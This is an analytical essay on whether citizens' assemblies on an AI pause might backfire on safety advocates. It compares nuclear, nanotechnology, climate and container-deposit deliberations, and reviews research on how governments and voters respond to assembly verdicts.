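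In the final survey, 59.5% of participants wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to abandon them, as Jung reported in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (2017). A majority also wanted the country to scale down nuclear power. The two answers are consistent, although The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) calls the combination ironic. Someone can want fewer reactors in future and still not want to write off 1.6 trillion won on two that are nearly a third built.

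Moon accepted the result and restarted construction. He asked those who had supported his pledge to "respect and accept" the recommendation too, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. According to The Diplomat, the vote for less nuclear power was likely to give his longer-term policy some legitimacy at home.

Supporters of nuclear power emphasised the vote to finish the reactors. On the day of the announcement, the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international body, issued a statement titled *South Korean public gives strong support for construction of new reactors* (2017). The title overstates the result, because participants had voted to complete two reactors already under way, and most of them wanted less nuclear power afterwards. Aju Daily, a Korean news outlet, reported the vote as a blow to Moon's "nuclear-exit" policy.

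Moon also faced criticism for putting the question to citizens at all. The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* argues that voters had given him the power to decide and that he failed in his responsibility by handing the decision to citizens. His opponents in the nuclear industry had not forced the poll on him. He could have tried to keep his pledge, but he instead sought a decision that both sides might accept.

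*Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes*, a statistical study of this poll and a later one on spent fuel, found that the Shin-Gori process changed people's minds, but not in one overall direction. Small-group discussion had the most effect on whether participants switched. The televised debates tended to favour stopping construction, while the experts' debates tended to favour resuming it. The balance between such sessions could therefore affect the result of a close vote on AI, even if every session is fair.

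Greenpeace and local residents sued the nuclear regulator over the construction permit for the two reactors and lost at the Supreme Court in August 2021, as Baek reported in *Final Defeat at the Supreme Court in Lawsuit to Cancel Approval*. By January 2026, 70% of South Koreans thought construction of new nuclear plants should go ahead as planned, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*. The anti-nuclear cause had clearly lost ground by then, but more than eight years had passed since the 471 people voted in 2017, and no evidence connects their votes to the later opinion.

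### A nuclear waste jury in South Australia

In South Australia, a citizens' jury went against the government that had set it up. A royal commission recommended in May 2016 that the state build a facility to store other countries' nuclear waste. The state planned to charge for importing 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste, according to The Ecologist's *No way! South Australians reject international nuclear waste dump*.

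The state government then consulted the public in three stages. First, a jury of 50 people identified the parts of the commission's report that everyone needed to discuss. Officials then held information sessions across the state, and finally a second, much larger jury considered the plan itself. The government asked this jury under what circumstances, "if any", the state could store and dispose of nuclear waste from other countries, which explicitly allowed jurors to refuse.

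About 350 jurors met for six days over three weekends in October and November 2016 to consider a plan to store nuclear waste in South Australia. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports that they heard from more than 100 witnesses. Two-thirds of the jurors did not want the state to pursue the plan under any circumstances. The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016) lists their concerns as economics, trust, safety and a lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people.

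The premier, Jay Weatherill, did not treat this as final. He said the government had to consider all community views, and on 14 November he announced a referendum, according to Echo Education's *Should South Australia become the site of an international nuclear waste storage* (2016). But he lacked the votes in parliament to hold one. The government needed four more votes in the upper house, from either the opposition Liberals or the smaller parties, and had the support of neither, a Greens politician explains in *Is South Australia’s nuclear dumping plan dead*, an article reposted on the activist website Linksunten.

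The Liberal leader declared the plan dead in the week after the verdict. Nigel McBride, the head of the state's main business group, said that "between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead". According to another article on Linksunten, Weatherill also called the plan dead some months later and said that his party would not pursue it in government. McBride's remark suggests that the jury and the Liberals' opposition both mattered. A government with a secure majority might have ignored the jury, but if the upper house was hostile, the plan might have failed even without the jury's verdict.

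Environmental groups used the verdict of a process that some of their allies had distrusted. The Ecologist calls the jury part of an attempt to "manufacture support" for the plan but also presents its verdict as proof of the public's good sense. Conservation SA, a campaign group, cited the verdict in *Loud and Clear*, which says 70% of jurors opposed the plan and then quotes the jury's own figure of two-thirds. On the other side, World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* argued before the final weekend that the supposedly random jury gave too much weight to people who had opted in.

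This result is encouraging for advocates of AI safety in one way. Most of the jurors refused to accept the risk despite an expert commission's recommendation and the promise of a great deal of money. But they were refusing something that did not yet exist, whereas supporting a pause would mean stopping work that companies have already begun.

### Extinction Rebellion gets an assembly with a different question

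Extinction Rebellion, a British protest movement, wanted the government to cut the country's net emissions to zero by 2025. It also demanded that the government create a citizens' assembly on climate and ecological justice and be led by its decisions. When six parliamentary committees announced an assembly in June 2019, the movement's *Response to Select Committees announcing a Citizens’ Assembly* (2019) welcomed it as an "important first step". But the committees wanted to know how to reach net zero by 2050.

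The movement's tone had changed by November. In Extinction Rebellion's *Parliamentary Citizens’ Assembly on Climate Change* (2019), spokesperson Linda Doyle called waiting 30 years "a death sentence", although she said the country would need many more assemblies. When Climate Assembly UK opened in January 2020, Extinction Rebellion (2020) again welcomed the use of deliberation but said that the assembly had been "hamstrung" by the 2050 target and did not meet the movement's demand.

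Extinction Rebellion had helped to make the idea of a climate assembly famous, but it had no control over this one. The committees wrote the remit, and the House of Commons paid for the assembly with help from two charitable foundations. One of them, the Esmée Fairbairn Foundation, contributed £200,000, according to its *Launch of the Climate Assembly UK*.

After the assembly reported, the two sides disagreed about whether members had been free to choose an earlier date. Extinction Rebellion said that Parliament had not let members question the 2050 target or hear independent experts criticise it. Ross Clark, a columnist for The Spectator, replied that this was "simply not true" and that the members had discussed an earlier target, voted on it and rejected it.

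Clark was writing an opinion piece against the movement, but both accounts could be partly right. Assembly members can raise a proposal and vote on it even if no witness has argued for it. Such a vote is weak evidence of what they would have decided after hearing the arguments for 2025, but Clark could still write that ordinary citizens had considered and rejected the movement's central demand.

Extinction Rebellion boycotted Scotland's climate assembly, which disappointed ministers (The Herald, *Ministers disappointment Extinction Rebellion confirm boycott Scots climate assembly*). A boycott lets a movement say it had no part in an unfavourable result, but it also gives the movement less say over what assembly members hear.

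The movement for net zero by 2025 probably lost little through Climate Assembly UK. Its target was not government policy before the assembly and was not about to become policy. But the movement could no longer say that a citizens' assembly would obviously agree with it.

### Greenpeace and NanoJury UK

Greenpeace had much more influence over NanoJury UK, a 2005 citizens' jury on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. Doug Parr, Greenpeace UK's chief scientist, and Mark Welland, a materials scientist at Cambridge, came up with the idea. Their organisations sponsored the jury with the Guardian newspaper and a research centre at Newcastle University, and the research centre ran it.

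Parr gives his reasons in *NanoJury UK*. He thought the debate over genetically modified crops had focused too narrowly on risk, and he wanted the public to influence a technology before governments and companies had committed themselves to it. He thought a credible group of sponsors was more likely to achieve this than "endless Greenpeace policy papers". Singh's *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement* reports that Parr also expected the jury to expose who held power over research.

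The jurors came from around Halifax in West Yorkshire, and accounts of their number range from 16 to 25. They spent the first half of the process on young people and exclusion, a subject they had chosen, and the second half on nanotechnology. The organisers chose the witnesses for the second half, including Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, who argued to the jury for the moratorium on nanotechnology that his group was campaigning for.

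The jurors wrote 20 recommendations and did not ask for a moratorium in any of them. Six had unanimous support, according to *Democratic Technologies*, a 2007 report on public engagement with nanotechnology. NanoJury UK's *Our provisional recommendations* gives these six in full. The jurors wanted companies to test manufactured nanoparticles as if they were new substances, under controlled conditions, before releasing them into the environment, and to label them in plain English. They also asked for more openness about public spending, and for that money to go to health and environmental problems and to technologies that bring jobs. One of the ten recommendations with only weak support was for fewer ethical controls and less red tape.

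Each sponsor used the result differently. Greenpeace's *nanojury* page summarises it as a call for a greater public say and more emphasis on health, equity and environmental protection. The summary is fair, but it omits the jurors' wish for investment in jobs. Foresight Institute's *Nanojury UK verdict overall positive* quotes Parr endorsing the jury's research priorities.

Parr was less enthusiastic at the launch. In *Nanojury UK*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, Richard Jones, a scientist who took part in the process, describes "a slight air of disappointment" in Parr, who pointed out that the recommendations did not mention a moratorium. Two months later Parr called the recommendations "a mixture of the obvious and the implausible", but argued that they posed fundamental challenges to science policy. He took the research priorities and the demand for testing before release as support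 for "a cautionary approach not a dash for cash".

Welland talked mainly about the integrity of the process and said he was very satisfied with it. The Guardian, which had meant to publicise the jury, ran only a short piece. Jones thought that other papers stayed away because a rival was the media sponsor, and that a different result would have received much more coverage. The Newcastle centre benefited, because the jury impressed the BBC's Today programme, which commissioned the centre to run one on youth crime.

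People outside the sponsoring group found the result reassuring. The official who spoke for the government at the launch seemed to Jones to think the jurors had nearly endorsed its approach. An executive from a nanotechnology company was comfortable with the recommendations. An editorial in *Nature* concluded from the jury that only "die-hard anti-technologists" saw nanotechnology as a serious threat to their values. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon wrote in *Reflecting upon the UK's Citizens' Jury on Nanotechnologies* (2006) that science and business need not fear that public engagement would only bring out worries about risk.

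Here an environmental group helped pay for a deliberation, and the jurors heard the case for a moratorium but did not endorse it. A leading scientific journal then used the result against opponents of the technology. That is close to what premises 4 and 5 predict. The harm was probably small, because the press took little interest and the government did not act on the result in either direction. Singh writes that the Department of Trade and Industry promised a reply in September 2005 and never gave one.

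The People's Inquiry on Nanotechnology and the Environment went further towards a halt than NanoJury did. In 2006, its members recommended that nobody use nanoparticles to clean up contaminated land until more was known about their long-term effects. *Democratic Technologies* reports that this inquiry, unlike NanoJury, had received a formal response, from the Environment Agency. The participants were considering a specific use, and the agency had a decision to make about it. Other differences between the two groups may also have mattered, but a jury may call for a halt to one use of a technology even if it won't call for a halt to all of it.

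### Climate assemblies that went further than governments

Some assemblies have also wanted more action than the governments that convened them. President Emmanuel Macron created the French Citizens' Convention for Climate in April 2019 in response to the gilets jaunes protest movement (The Irish Times, *Macron to receive citizens convention members following climate report*). He asked its 150 members, chosen by lottery, how to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". He also promised to send their proposals "unfiltered" to parliament or a referendum.

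The members adopted 149 proposals in June 2020. The most contested, lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour, still won 60% of the vote, according to Bürgerrat's *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations*. Part of this agreement came from the process. *Deliberating on climate action* (2021), by researchers who watched the debates, notes that the convention strongly emphasised consensus and left little room for dissent. The members also had a lot of help from technical and legal experts.

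Macron accepted all but three of the proposals, but the climate bill his government sent to parliament contained fewer than half of them, according to the German broadcaster DW. At their last meeting, the members gave the government's response 3.7 out of 10 overall and 2.5 for whether it would achieve the 40% emissions cut, according to Modern Ghana's *Citizens panel slams French government response*.

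LSE's *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* is more positive. It finds that the government implemented 20% of the recommendations, and that the convention had more effect than most people assumed. Twenty percent is low given the promise to pass on everything unfiltered, but quite high for an advisory body whose proposals would have changed how people drive, build and shop. The convention gave climate campaigners a long list of measures to demand, and they could also complain that the promise had been broken.

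*Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation* (Lage, Thema and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader comparison. It counts the "sufficiency" measures recommended by 11 climate assemblies, ten national and one for the whole European Union. Sufficiency here means reducing how much people consume and produce, such as by flying less or heating less space, instead of relying only on cleaner technology. Governments tend to avoid such measures because they expect voters to resent them.

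Eight of the countries had also written official energy and climate plans, so the researchers could compare these with the citizens' recommendations. Sufficiency featured in 40% of the measures the citizens recommended (240 of 596), but in only 8% of those in the governments' plans (66 of 812). The citizens also relied more on regulation, which made up 34% of the instruments for their sufficiency measures, compared with 11% in the governments' plans. Scotland's assembly, which Extinction Rebellion had boycotted, backed a tax on frequent flyers with 78% support.

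These figures make it hard to argue that ordinary people always choose mild measures when given time to deliberate. But Lage and colleagues measured the kind of policy, not how much carbon it would save, so an assembly could score highly with many small restrictions. They also removed measures that fewer than half of the members supported, so the average approval rate of 93% covers only proposals that passed and can't show how likely a demanding proposal is to pass.

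Nearly all these climate assemblies began from the position that emissions had to fall, and several had a target and a date. Members could debate how to cut emissions without first settling whether climate change was real. An AI assembly would have no such starting point unless its remit supplied one, and critics would probably attack a remit that told members frontier systems threaten human survival.

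### Questions, promises and what was there to lose

The cases differ in who lost, who had set the question, and what the sponsor had promised.

| Case | Who was disappointed | Who set the question | Sponsor's promise | Policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin-Gori, 2017 | The president and opponents of nuclear power | The government | To respect the result | Builders resumed work on the reactors |
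| South Australia, 2016 | The state government | The state government | None; the jury gave advice | The government dropped the plan |
| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | Extinction Rebellion | Parliamentary committees | None; the assembly gave advice | The 2050 target stayed |
| NanoJury UK, 2005 | Greenpeace, in part | The sponsors and organisers | A government reply | No moratorium and no formal reply by 2007 |
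| French convention, 2020 | Its members | The president | To pass on proposals "unfiltered" | The government implemented about a fifth |

Who set the question mattered most in the British climate case, where Extinction Rebellion asked for an assembly on one question and Parliament held one on another. Advocates who call for a government assembly on AI run the same risk, because a minister could agree to hold one but ask it how the country can make the most of AI. Setting the question still doesn't guarantee the desired answer. The South Australian government wrote its own question and Greenpeace helped design NanoJury, but neither got the answer it wanted.

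An assembly's result is harder to set aside when its sponsor has promised to follow it. Moon had promised to respect the result, so one vote decided the future of two reactors, and he could not easily have gone back on it. Weatherill had made no such promise and could still try for a referendum. Macron promised too much, and members publicly gave him low marks. People who want binding assemblies on AI should therefore want to know the question first. A binding vote on a pause could commit a reluctant government to pausing, but it could also commit a sympathetic government to doing nothing.

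Most of the disappointing results also contained something the losing side could use. The Korean participants wanted less nuclear power in future, and the British jurors wanted safety tests before companies released nanoparticles. Only the South Australian jury gave its sponsor almost nothing. How the losers responded also mattered. Greenpeace found its own priorities in the recommendations and publicised them, and Moon could cite the vote to scale down nuclear power. Extinction Rebellion spent much of its effort explaining why the assembly didn't count. Its complaint about the remit was reasonable, but this response left its opponents free to describe the result.

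How much a cause loses from an unfavourable assembly depends on what it could have won without one. Moon had recently won an election and made a clear pledge, and construction was already suspended, so he gave up something he might well have achieved. Greenpeace and Extinction Rebellion lost much less, because no government was ready to adopt a moratorium or a 2025 target. Advocates of an AI pause have mostly been in the same position as these two groups, but they would have more to lose from an assembly if a government came close to acting.

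### How closely these cases resemble AI

The Korean case resembles a pause on AI in one important respect, because participants had to decide whether to stop something that had already cost a lot of money. Companies have spent far more than 1,600 billion won on data centres and models, and an assembly might be reluctant to waste that money. The equivalent of the Korean answer would be to let companies keep the systems they have and to restrict the more capable ones that come next. Many advocates of a pause would be content with that. It would be a serious defeat for them only if the assembly counted the next generation of models as already started and let companies finish it.

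None of these cases shows how members of an AI assembly would respond to arguments about competition with China, which they would hear often. South Korea did not have to consider whether a rival would finish its reactors first, and the South Australian jurors could refuse the waste without fearing that another country would store it and become more powerful. The waste facility would also have affected identifiable communities, some of which had not consented to it, whereas loss of control over an AI system threatens no particular group. Members may therefore find that risk easier to set aside.

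NanoJury is the closest match in subject, since it dealt with a new technology that companies were beginning to sell while its dangers were still uncertain. Its jurors turned a warning about the whole technology into requests for testing and labelling, much like the American voters who preferred safety standards to a bar on more powerful AI. But most people in 2005 had barely heard of nanotechnology, and the jurors present at the launch said they had not become more negative as they learned about it, according to Greenpeace's *Report on the Presentation of the Provisional Recommendations of NanoJury UK* (2005). An AI assembly would start with members who already use the technology, and in the United States most people already think it is moving too fast.

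The organisers of Climate Assembly UK balanced its members by their attitudes to climate change as well as by age, education and similar characteristics. An assembly on AI could easily do the same with attitudes to AI, though the Swiss one did not. Balancing opinions makes it harder for the losing side to claim that the lottery produced an unusual group, a complaint people made about the South Australian jury even before it had voted.

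These cases don't show how often assemblies go against the people who wanted them. The OECD database that the Institute for Government used holds 320 citizens' assemblies and juries, and these few cases are well known largely because somebody was disappointed. An assembly that agreed with its advocates would attract much less attention from journalists and researchers. To estimate how often advocates regret an assembly, researchers would need a list of what they hoped for before each one began, and nobody appears to have compiled one.

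## Whether an unfavourable result would be cited, and what sponsorship changes

Premise 4 contains two claims: that opponents of frontier-risk policy would cite an assembly's unfavourable result, and that decisions would change as a result. The first is easy to believe, because people with a stake in a policy take citizens' juries seriously and sometimes act against one before it has met. The political scientist Carolyn Hendriks saw this happen in Australia in 2001, when she managed the public research for a review of drink containers.

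### The jury that the drinks industry walked away from

The government of New South Wales wanted to know whether to introduce a small deposit on drink containers, which buyers would get back when they returned the empties. Environmental groups and local councils supported the idea, but beverage and packaging companies had opposed it for decades. Stuart White, the researcher who led the review, writes in The Fifth Estate's *Spin the bottle* that these companies had paid for modest anti-litter campaigns and that governments had resisted deposits in return.

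For the *Independent Review of Container Deposit Legislation in New South Wales* (White, 2001), White's team weighed the costs and benefits of deposits and studied public opinion in two ways. The first was a "televote", in which researchers surveyed 400 randomly chosen residents by phone, sent them balanced information and surveyed them again. White reports that support for deposits fell from 71% to 59% after people read the arguments. The second was a citizens' jury, which was to hear from both sides over three days.

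The companies entered this process reluctantly and became more hostile as it went on. Interest groups from both sides worked on the background papers in four meetings with the organisers. Hendriks (2002) reports in *Institutions of Deliberative Democratic Processes and Interest Groups* that the companies called the jury biased, and pointless because their own market surveys already measured public opinion. They lobbied the premier and the environment minister, then withdrew a week before the jury met. According to White, the immediate cause was a televote question about refillable containers. The organisers dropped the question, but the companies did not respond to an invitation to give evidence to the jury.

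The organisers also turned away the groups still willing to speak, because a jury that heard only from supporters of deposits would have looked rigged. Officials from two state environment agencies gave presentations instead, and an American academic gave one by phone. White answered the jurors' questions himself, putting the case for each side in turn. This was risky because he was also leading the review, which later found in favour of deposits. An independent evaluator still judged the event open and rigorous, within the limits that the missing witnesses imposed.

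Only 11 jurors remained at the end, and all backed deposits. The evaluator found that they already tended to favour deposits when they arrived. The companies had expected jurors to see them as the "evil" private sector, but many jurors were in business themselves. The jurors' report asked the government to involve industry in designing the scheme and to split any extra cost between companies and consumers.

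Hendriks points out that interest groups supply a jury with information, and that their presence helps to persuade everyone else that the result is fair. A group that expects to lose can withhold both. If the main AI developers refused to give evidence to an assembly on a pause, the organisers might feel obliged to exclude safety advocates too, as happened in New South Wales. The members would then hear about loss of control only from officials and academics, and the companies could still call the process one-sided.

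The state's Labor government decided against deposits, although the jury unanimously supported them, as did a majority in the televote, and the cost-benefit analysis was favourable. UTS (2020), the university where White works, says that environmental groups and councils then made the review a major part of their campaigns. A legislator in the neighbouring Australian Capital Territory said she had thought the idea "dead in the water" until the report revived it (ACT Hansard). In 2015 a premier from the rival Liberal party promised a deposit scheme, which has operated since 1 December 2017, according to NSW EPA's *Statutory review* (2025).

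The jury seems to have had little to do with this. In UTS's account, campaigners praise the review's economic analysis and its rebuttal of the industry's arguments, but nobody mentions the 11 jurors. Hendriks titles her chapter on the case in *The Politics of Public Deliberation* "Deliberation Wasted".

### When interest groups choose to take part

Other groups have responded differently from the drinks companies. Hendriks (2006), in *When the forum meets interest politics*, compared four citizens' forums and found that groups' responses ranged from cooperation to disruptive withdrawal. Groups with a stake in the outcome were most likely to support a forum when the political climate gave them a practical reason to make their case in public. Four cases can't show how often each response occurs, but the pattern fits AI quite well.

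AI companies have cooperated with deliberations on smart glasses and AI agents, where the worst likely outcome was a request for better privacy controls. An assembly on whether to halt their research would threaten them much more. Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, so the companies would have little reason to want such an assembly, while advocates of a pause would have more to gain from it.

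Those incentives can reverse once the members have voted. If the members reject a pause, a company that had called the assembly unrepresentative could cite it approvingly. Advocates who had called for the assembly might complain about its witnesses, much as Extinction Rebellion complained about the remit of Climate Assembly UK.

### What governments take from a list of recommendations

Citing a result is easy, so the second claim in premise 4 matters more. Some of the best evidence on whether governments act on what participants recommend comes from Spain. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) used official records and 162 interviews to find out what had happened, at least three years later, to 571 proposals from 39 local exercises in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid. The exercises were mainly participatory budgets, strategic plans and advisory councils, and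 most of them differed a good deal from a citizens' assembly.

Local authorities had fully carried out 36% of the proposals, modified or partly carried out another 32%, and rejected or abandoned the rest. Their choices followed a clear pattern, which the researchers estimated with a statistical model that controlled for other differences between the proposals.

| Type of proposal | Chance of full adoption | Chance of rejection |
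|---|---|---|
| Fits existing policy | 42% | 24% |
| Challenges existing policy | 26% | 40% |
| Low cost | 49% | 21% |
| High cost | 24% | 44% |
| Strong support from both politicians and officials | 46% | 20% |
| Strong support from only one of them, or neither | 17% | 50% |

Font and colleagues conclude that authorities listen selectively, and that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead even if no participant had asked for them. They also suspect that their figures make the authorities look more responsive than they are, because the worst-run exercises left few records to study. National governments can be just as selective. According to a count in *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022), the French government rejected 53% of the climate convention's proposals and watered down or otherwise modified another 37%. LSE's finding that the government implemented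 a fifth of them is less harsh, but by both counts most of the proposals went unfulfilled.

A pause would do badly on all three measures in the table, because it would be expensive, it would challenge existing policy, and few governments want one. A vote against a pause leaves existing policy in place, so a minister can accept it immediately, without new spending or legislation. Selective adoption therefore favours opponents of a pause even if the minister has no strong view about AI.

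But a government that accepts advice to do nothing usually does what it would have done anyway. As in the Shin-Gori case, the vote does real harm only if the government would otherwise have acted, and ministers in most countries today are a long way from stopping a training run.

Marx says in *Institutionalizing Deliberative Mini-Publics and the Politics of Strategic Use* that politicians can also use an assembly for their own ends before it reports, at the commissioning and design stages. Many reformers hope that permanent assemblies with fixed rules would prevent this. Marx expects such rules to restrain the cruder kinds of interference, but suspects that some interference would move into administrative choices that outsiders seldom notice, such as what information members receive.

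### Whether a verdict sways people who were not there

An unfavourable verdict could also affect policy indirectly, by changing what voters think. Sloman, Kupor and Yokum (2021), in *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference?*, tested this in five online experiments with 1,359 people. They told participants how a representative group had changed its mind after three days of deliberation, but gave them no new arguments about the policies.

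In the first experiment, 99 people rated four American policies on a seven-point scale, read about the group's change of mind, and rated the policies again. In the table, a rating above 3.5 counts as support.

| Policy | Support within the deliberating group | Support among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Savings accounts for newborns | Fell from 43% to 13% | Fell from 70% to 47% |
| $15 minimum wage | Fell from 54% to 39% | Fell from 65% to 56% |
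| Making undocumented immigrants go home before applying for residence | Fell from 45% to 25% | Fell from 37% to 29% |
| Keeping foreign aid at its current level | Rose from 20% to 53% | Rose from 51% to 54% |

The first three shifts in readers' ratings were statistically significant, and the fourth was not. The effect on savings accounts is large for a task that took about three or four minutes. Readers may have been easy to move because few had an opinion about the policy beforehand. The size of the group's own change can't fully explain this effect, since the group moved slightly further on foreign aid and readers barely followed. The shift was nine points on the minimum wage, an issue on which most Americans have a view.

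Readers changed their views on three policies, the same three that had lost support in the deliberating group. Only one policy had gained support there, which is too few to show that news of lost support persuades people more than news of gained support. Still, the experiment gives advocates of a pause no reason to think that the public would ignore an assembly's vote against one.

There are reasons to expect a weaker effect outside an experiment. The same people answered before and after, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. However, three of the later experiments compared separate groups of people instead, and opinion moved on several of the policies across all five studies. The participants also read that the group fully represented the country's voters and had studied impartial briefings, with no opponent to dispute this as there would be in a real debate.

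Earlier research has produced mixed results. Sloman and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which a mini-public's recommendations changed opinion on some energy policies but not on others. They also cite a study on tax increases in which a mini-public's verdict had about as much influence as a political party's position. If that is typical, an opponent of frontier rules who leads a large party can already have about as much influence without an assembly.

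Many voters also don't trust mini-publics very much. In surveys in three American states, Már and Gastil (2021, *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*) found that voters were on average unsure about the panels or inclined to distrust them. Trust was higher among people of colour, poorer people and the young. Már and Gastil also note that most deliberative experiments influence neither policy nor public opinion.

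### People who dislike the verdict

People who want a pause would be disappointed by a vote against it and might refuse to accept the result. Germann and colleagues studied this kind of disappointment in Ireland by presenting 1,309 people with a fictitious political decision that always went against each person's stated preference. They randomly varied whether a mini-public had considered the matter first, whether the decision followed its recommendation, and whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision.

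People who disliked a decision thought the process fairer and were more willing to accept the outcome when a mini-public had recommended it than when there was no mini-public. Most of that benefit disappeared when the mini-public had taken their side but was overruled. It made no difference whether politicians or voters had overruled it. The effects came mainly from people with little trust in politics.

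If an assembly on AI rejected a pause and the government agreed, supporters of a pause would probably accept the defeat more readily than they would an ordinary ministerial decision, and inaction would be easier to defend. But a government that ignored an assembly's support for a pause would be roughly where it would have been without the assembly, facing little extra penalty for inaction.

This shouldn't trouble advocates who think a fair process ought to settle the question, but it would trouble those who depend on public anger, especially as the distrustful people who fill protest marches seem to respond most. People who accept a defeat may not have changed their minds, however, and they can still campaign for another decision. The experiment also used invented decisions, and people might be less forgiving about a danger they think could kill their children.

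### Who would quote a dismissal

A statement that extinction risk is unreal would be the most useful verdict an assembly could reach for opponents. A developer facing compulsory tests or a minister who had just announced a new data centre would have reason to quote it. Some campaigners on bias or surveillance would quote it sincerely, because they already believe that talk of extinction wastes regulators' time.

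A developer would have to be careful about citing the Swiss members, though. They left frontier risk out of their proposals, but they also asked for a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. A company that claimed they spoke for the public would soon have to explain why it opposed the levy. An official who supported most of the proposals could cite them with much less embarrassment.

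No citizens' assembly on AI appears to have dismissed extinction risk, so nobody has had such a verdict to quote. No politician or company seems to have used the Swiss members' silence against frontier-risk policy in the year since they met. This is weak evidence that opponents would hold back, since few people outside Switzerland have heard of the Swiss assembly and most governments face no proposal that it could help defeat. The nearest precedent is still the *Nature* editorial that used NanoJury UK against critics of nanotechnology.

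Opponents would find dilution harder to use than an unfavourable vote. A headline such as "Citizens reject AI pause by 62 votes to 38" (an invented result) needs no explanation. To make the same point from a list of recommendations that omits frontier risk, an opponent has to persuade people that the members could have raised the subject and chose not to. Anyone who has read the remit or the witness list can challenge that claim.

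A critic of AI safety could still cite an assembly's silence without saying anything false. "Forty citizens spent four days on AI, and none of their 20 proposals was about human extinction" accurately describes the Swiss result. It would be equally accurate to reply that no witness is recorded as having explained the subject and that the members' votes are unpublished, but that reply is longer and duller, and would probably be less persuasive in a radio interview.

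Because governments adopt recommendations selectively, advocates have a reason to care about low-ranked proposals too. A sympathetic minister looking for support can pick the seventeenth of 20 recommendations and ignore the others, but only if the members wrote it. Even a modest, low-ranked proposal to test frontier systems would also undercut an opponent's claim that the assembly was silent on AI safety.

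### The imagined climate assembly of the early 1970s

Camille B., the Paris organiser who warned about dilution, feared a verdict that people would remember long after the evidence had changed. The comparison was with a hypothetical world assembly in the early 1970s that concluded that air pollution was important and climate change was a long-term problem. Decades later, people who wanted climate action would keep hearing that citizens had already considered the matter.

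Such a verdict would have been reasonable, because air pollution was visible and was making people ill. An assembly can weigh the evidence of its day sensibly and still reach a verdict that misleads anyone who quotes it 20 years later. The same could happen if members judge extinction risk from the AI systems they have used.

It is harder to believe that the verdict would have lasted, because temperatures kept rising and scientists kept publishing. If a politician in 1995 had relied on an assembly from 1972, the obvious reply would have been that a great deal had happened since. The container deposit review did stay in use for well over a decade, but only because campaigners wanted to use it and nobody had produced a better analysis. A verdict lasts only if people keep repeating it, and it lasts best when the facts don't change. An assembly member who last looked at the evidence on AI in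 2024 would already be badly out of date.

The comparison also assumes that there would be no second assembly. Camille B. thought the planned global exercise might be the only worldwide democratic deliberation on AI ever held. A national assembly seems unlikely to be the only one in its country, since a government can easily afford another citizens' jury, and each new one makes the last less authoritative. A global assembly is much harder to repeat, so the fear that there will be only one is more reasonable.

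However, AI differs from the climate in a way that supports Camille B. A misleading verdict on the climate does gradual damage, some of which later governments can limit by cutting emissions faster. If loss of control over an AI system is possible and permanent, a misleading verdict would only need to delay action until control was lost, which could be a few years. People might have forgotten an early dismissal of the risk by 2035, but it could still have mattered in 2028 if a government had otherwise been ready to act.

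### What a result means when a safety group has paid for it

Premise 5 is that sponsorship by safety advocates makes all this worse. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how it might. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a politician wants to know whether the public would favour binding rules on frontier systems if it were well informed. She can't inform everybody, so she treats an assembly as evidence. If the sponsor is neutral, she puts the probability that an assembly would back the rules at 0.8 if an informed public would favour them, and 0.4 if it would not. The second figure is well above zero because a small group can be unrepresentative and a witness can be unusually persuasive.

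Under Bayes' rule, her new odds are her earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. If the assembly backs the rules, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4, so her odds double. If it refuses, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, so her odds fall to a third of what they were. Starting from even odds, or 50%, she would move up to 67% or down to 25%.

Now suppose a safety group pays for the assembly, and she suspects the group of tilting the process, perhaps by choosing friendly witnesses. She thinks such an assembly would back the rules with a probability of 0.95 if the informed public favours them, and 0.6 if not. If the assembly backs the rules, her odds that the informed public favours them rise by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.6. If it refuses, those odds fall by a factor of 0.4 ÷ 0.05, or eight.

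| Sponsor | Her belief at the start | After the assembly backs the rules | After the assembly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| Safety group she suspects of tilting | 50% | 61% | 11% |

She discounts the favourable result because friendly witnesses might have produced it anyway. The unfavourable result counts for more, because the members refused to back the rules even after hearing a case that she believes the sponsor had stacked in favour of them. By the same reasoning, if an assembly funded by an AI company backed strict rules, its support would be unusually good evidence for those rules.

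The table makes sponsorship look worse than it is, because it doesn't show how often each result occurs. The politician starts from even odds and expects a neutral assembly to refuse 40% of the time, but a tilted one only 22.5% of the time. If she weights each of her two possible later beliefs by how likely she is to reach it, the average is 50% with either sponsor. So if she is right about the tilt, the safety group gets frequent small gains and an occasional heavy loss, which cancel out on average.

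The safety group loses on average when her suspicion of it is unfounded. Suppose it pays for the assembly but leaves the witnesses and agenda to independent organisers, so the true probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.4, but she doesn't believe the organisers are independent. The assembly backs the rules 60% of the time, which raises her belief only to 61%, and refuses 40% of the time, which lowers it to 11%. Her average belief afterwards is about 41%, lower than it would have been without an assembly. A scrupulous sponsor with a partisan reputation therefore does worst, which is unfair but consistent with premise 5.

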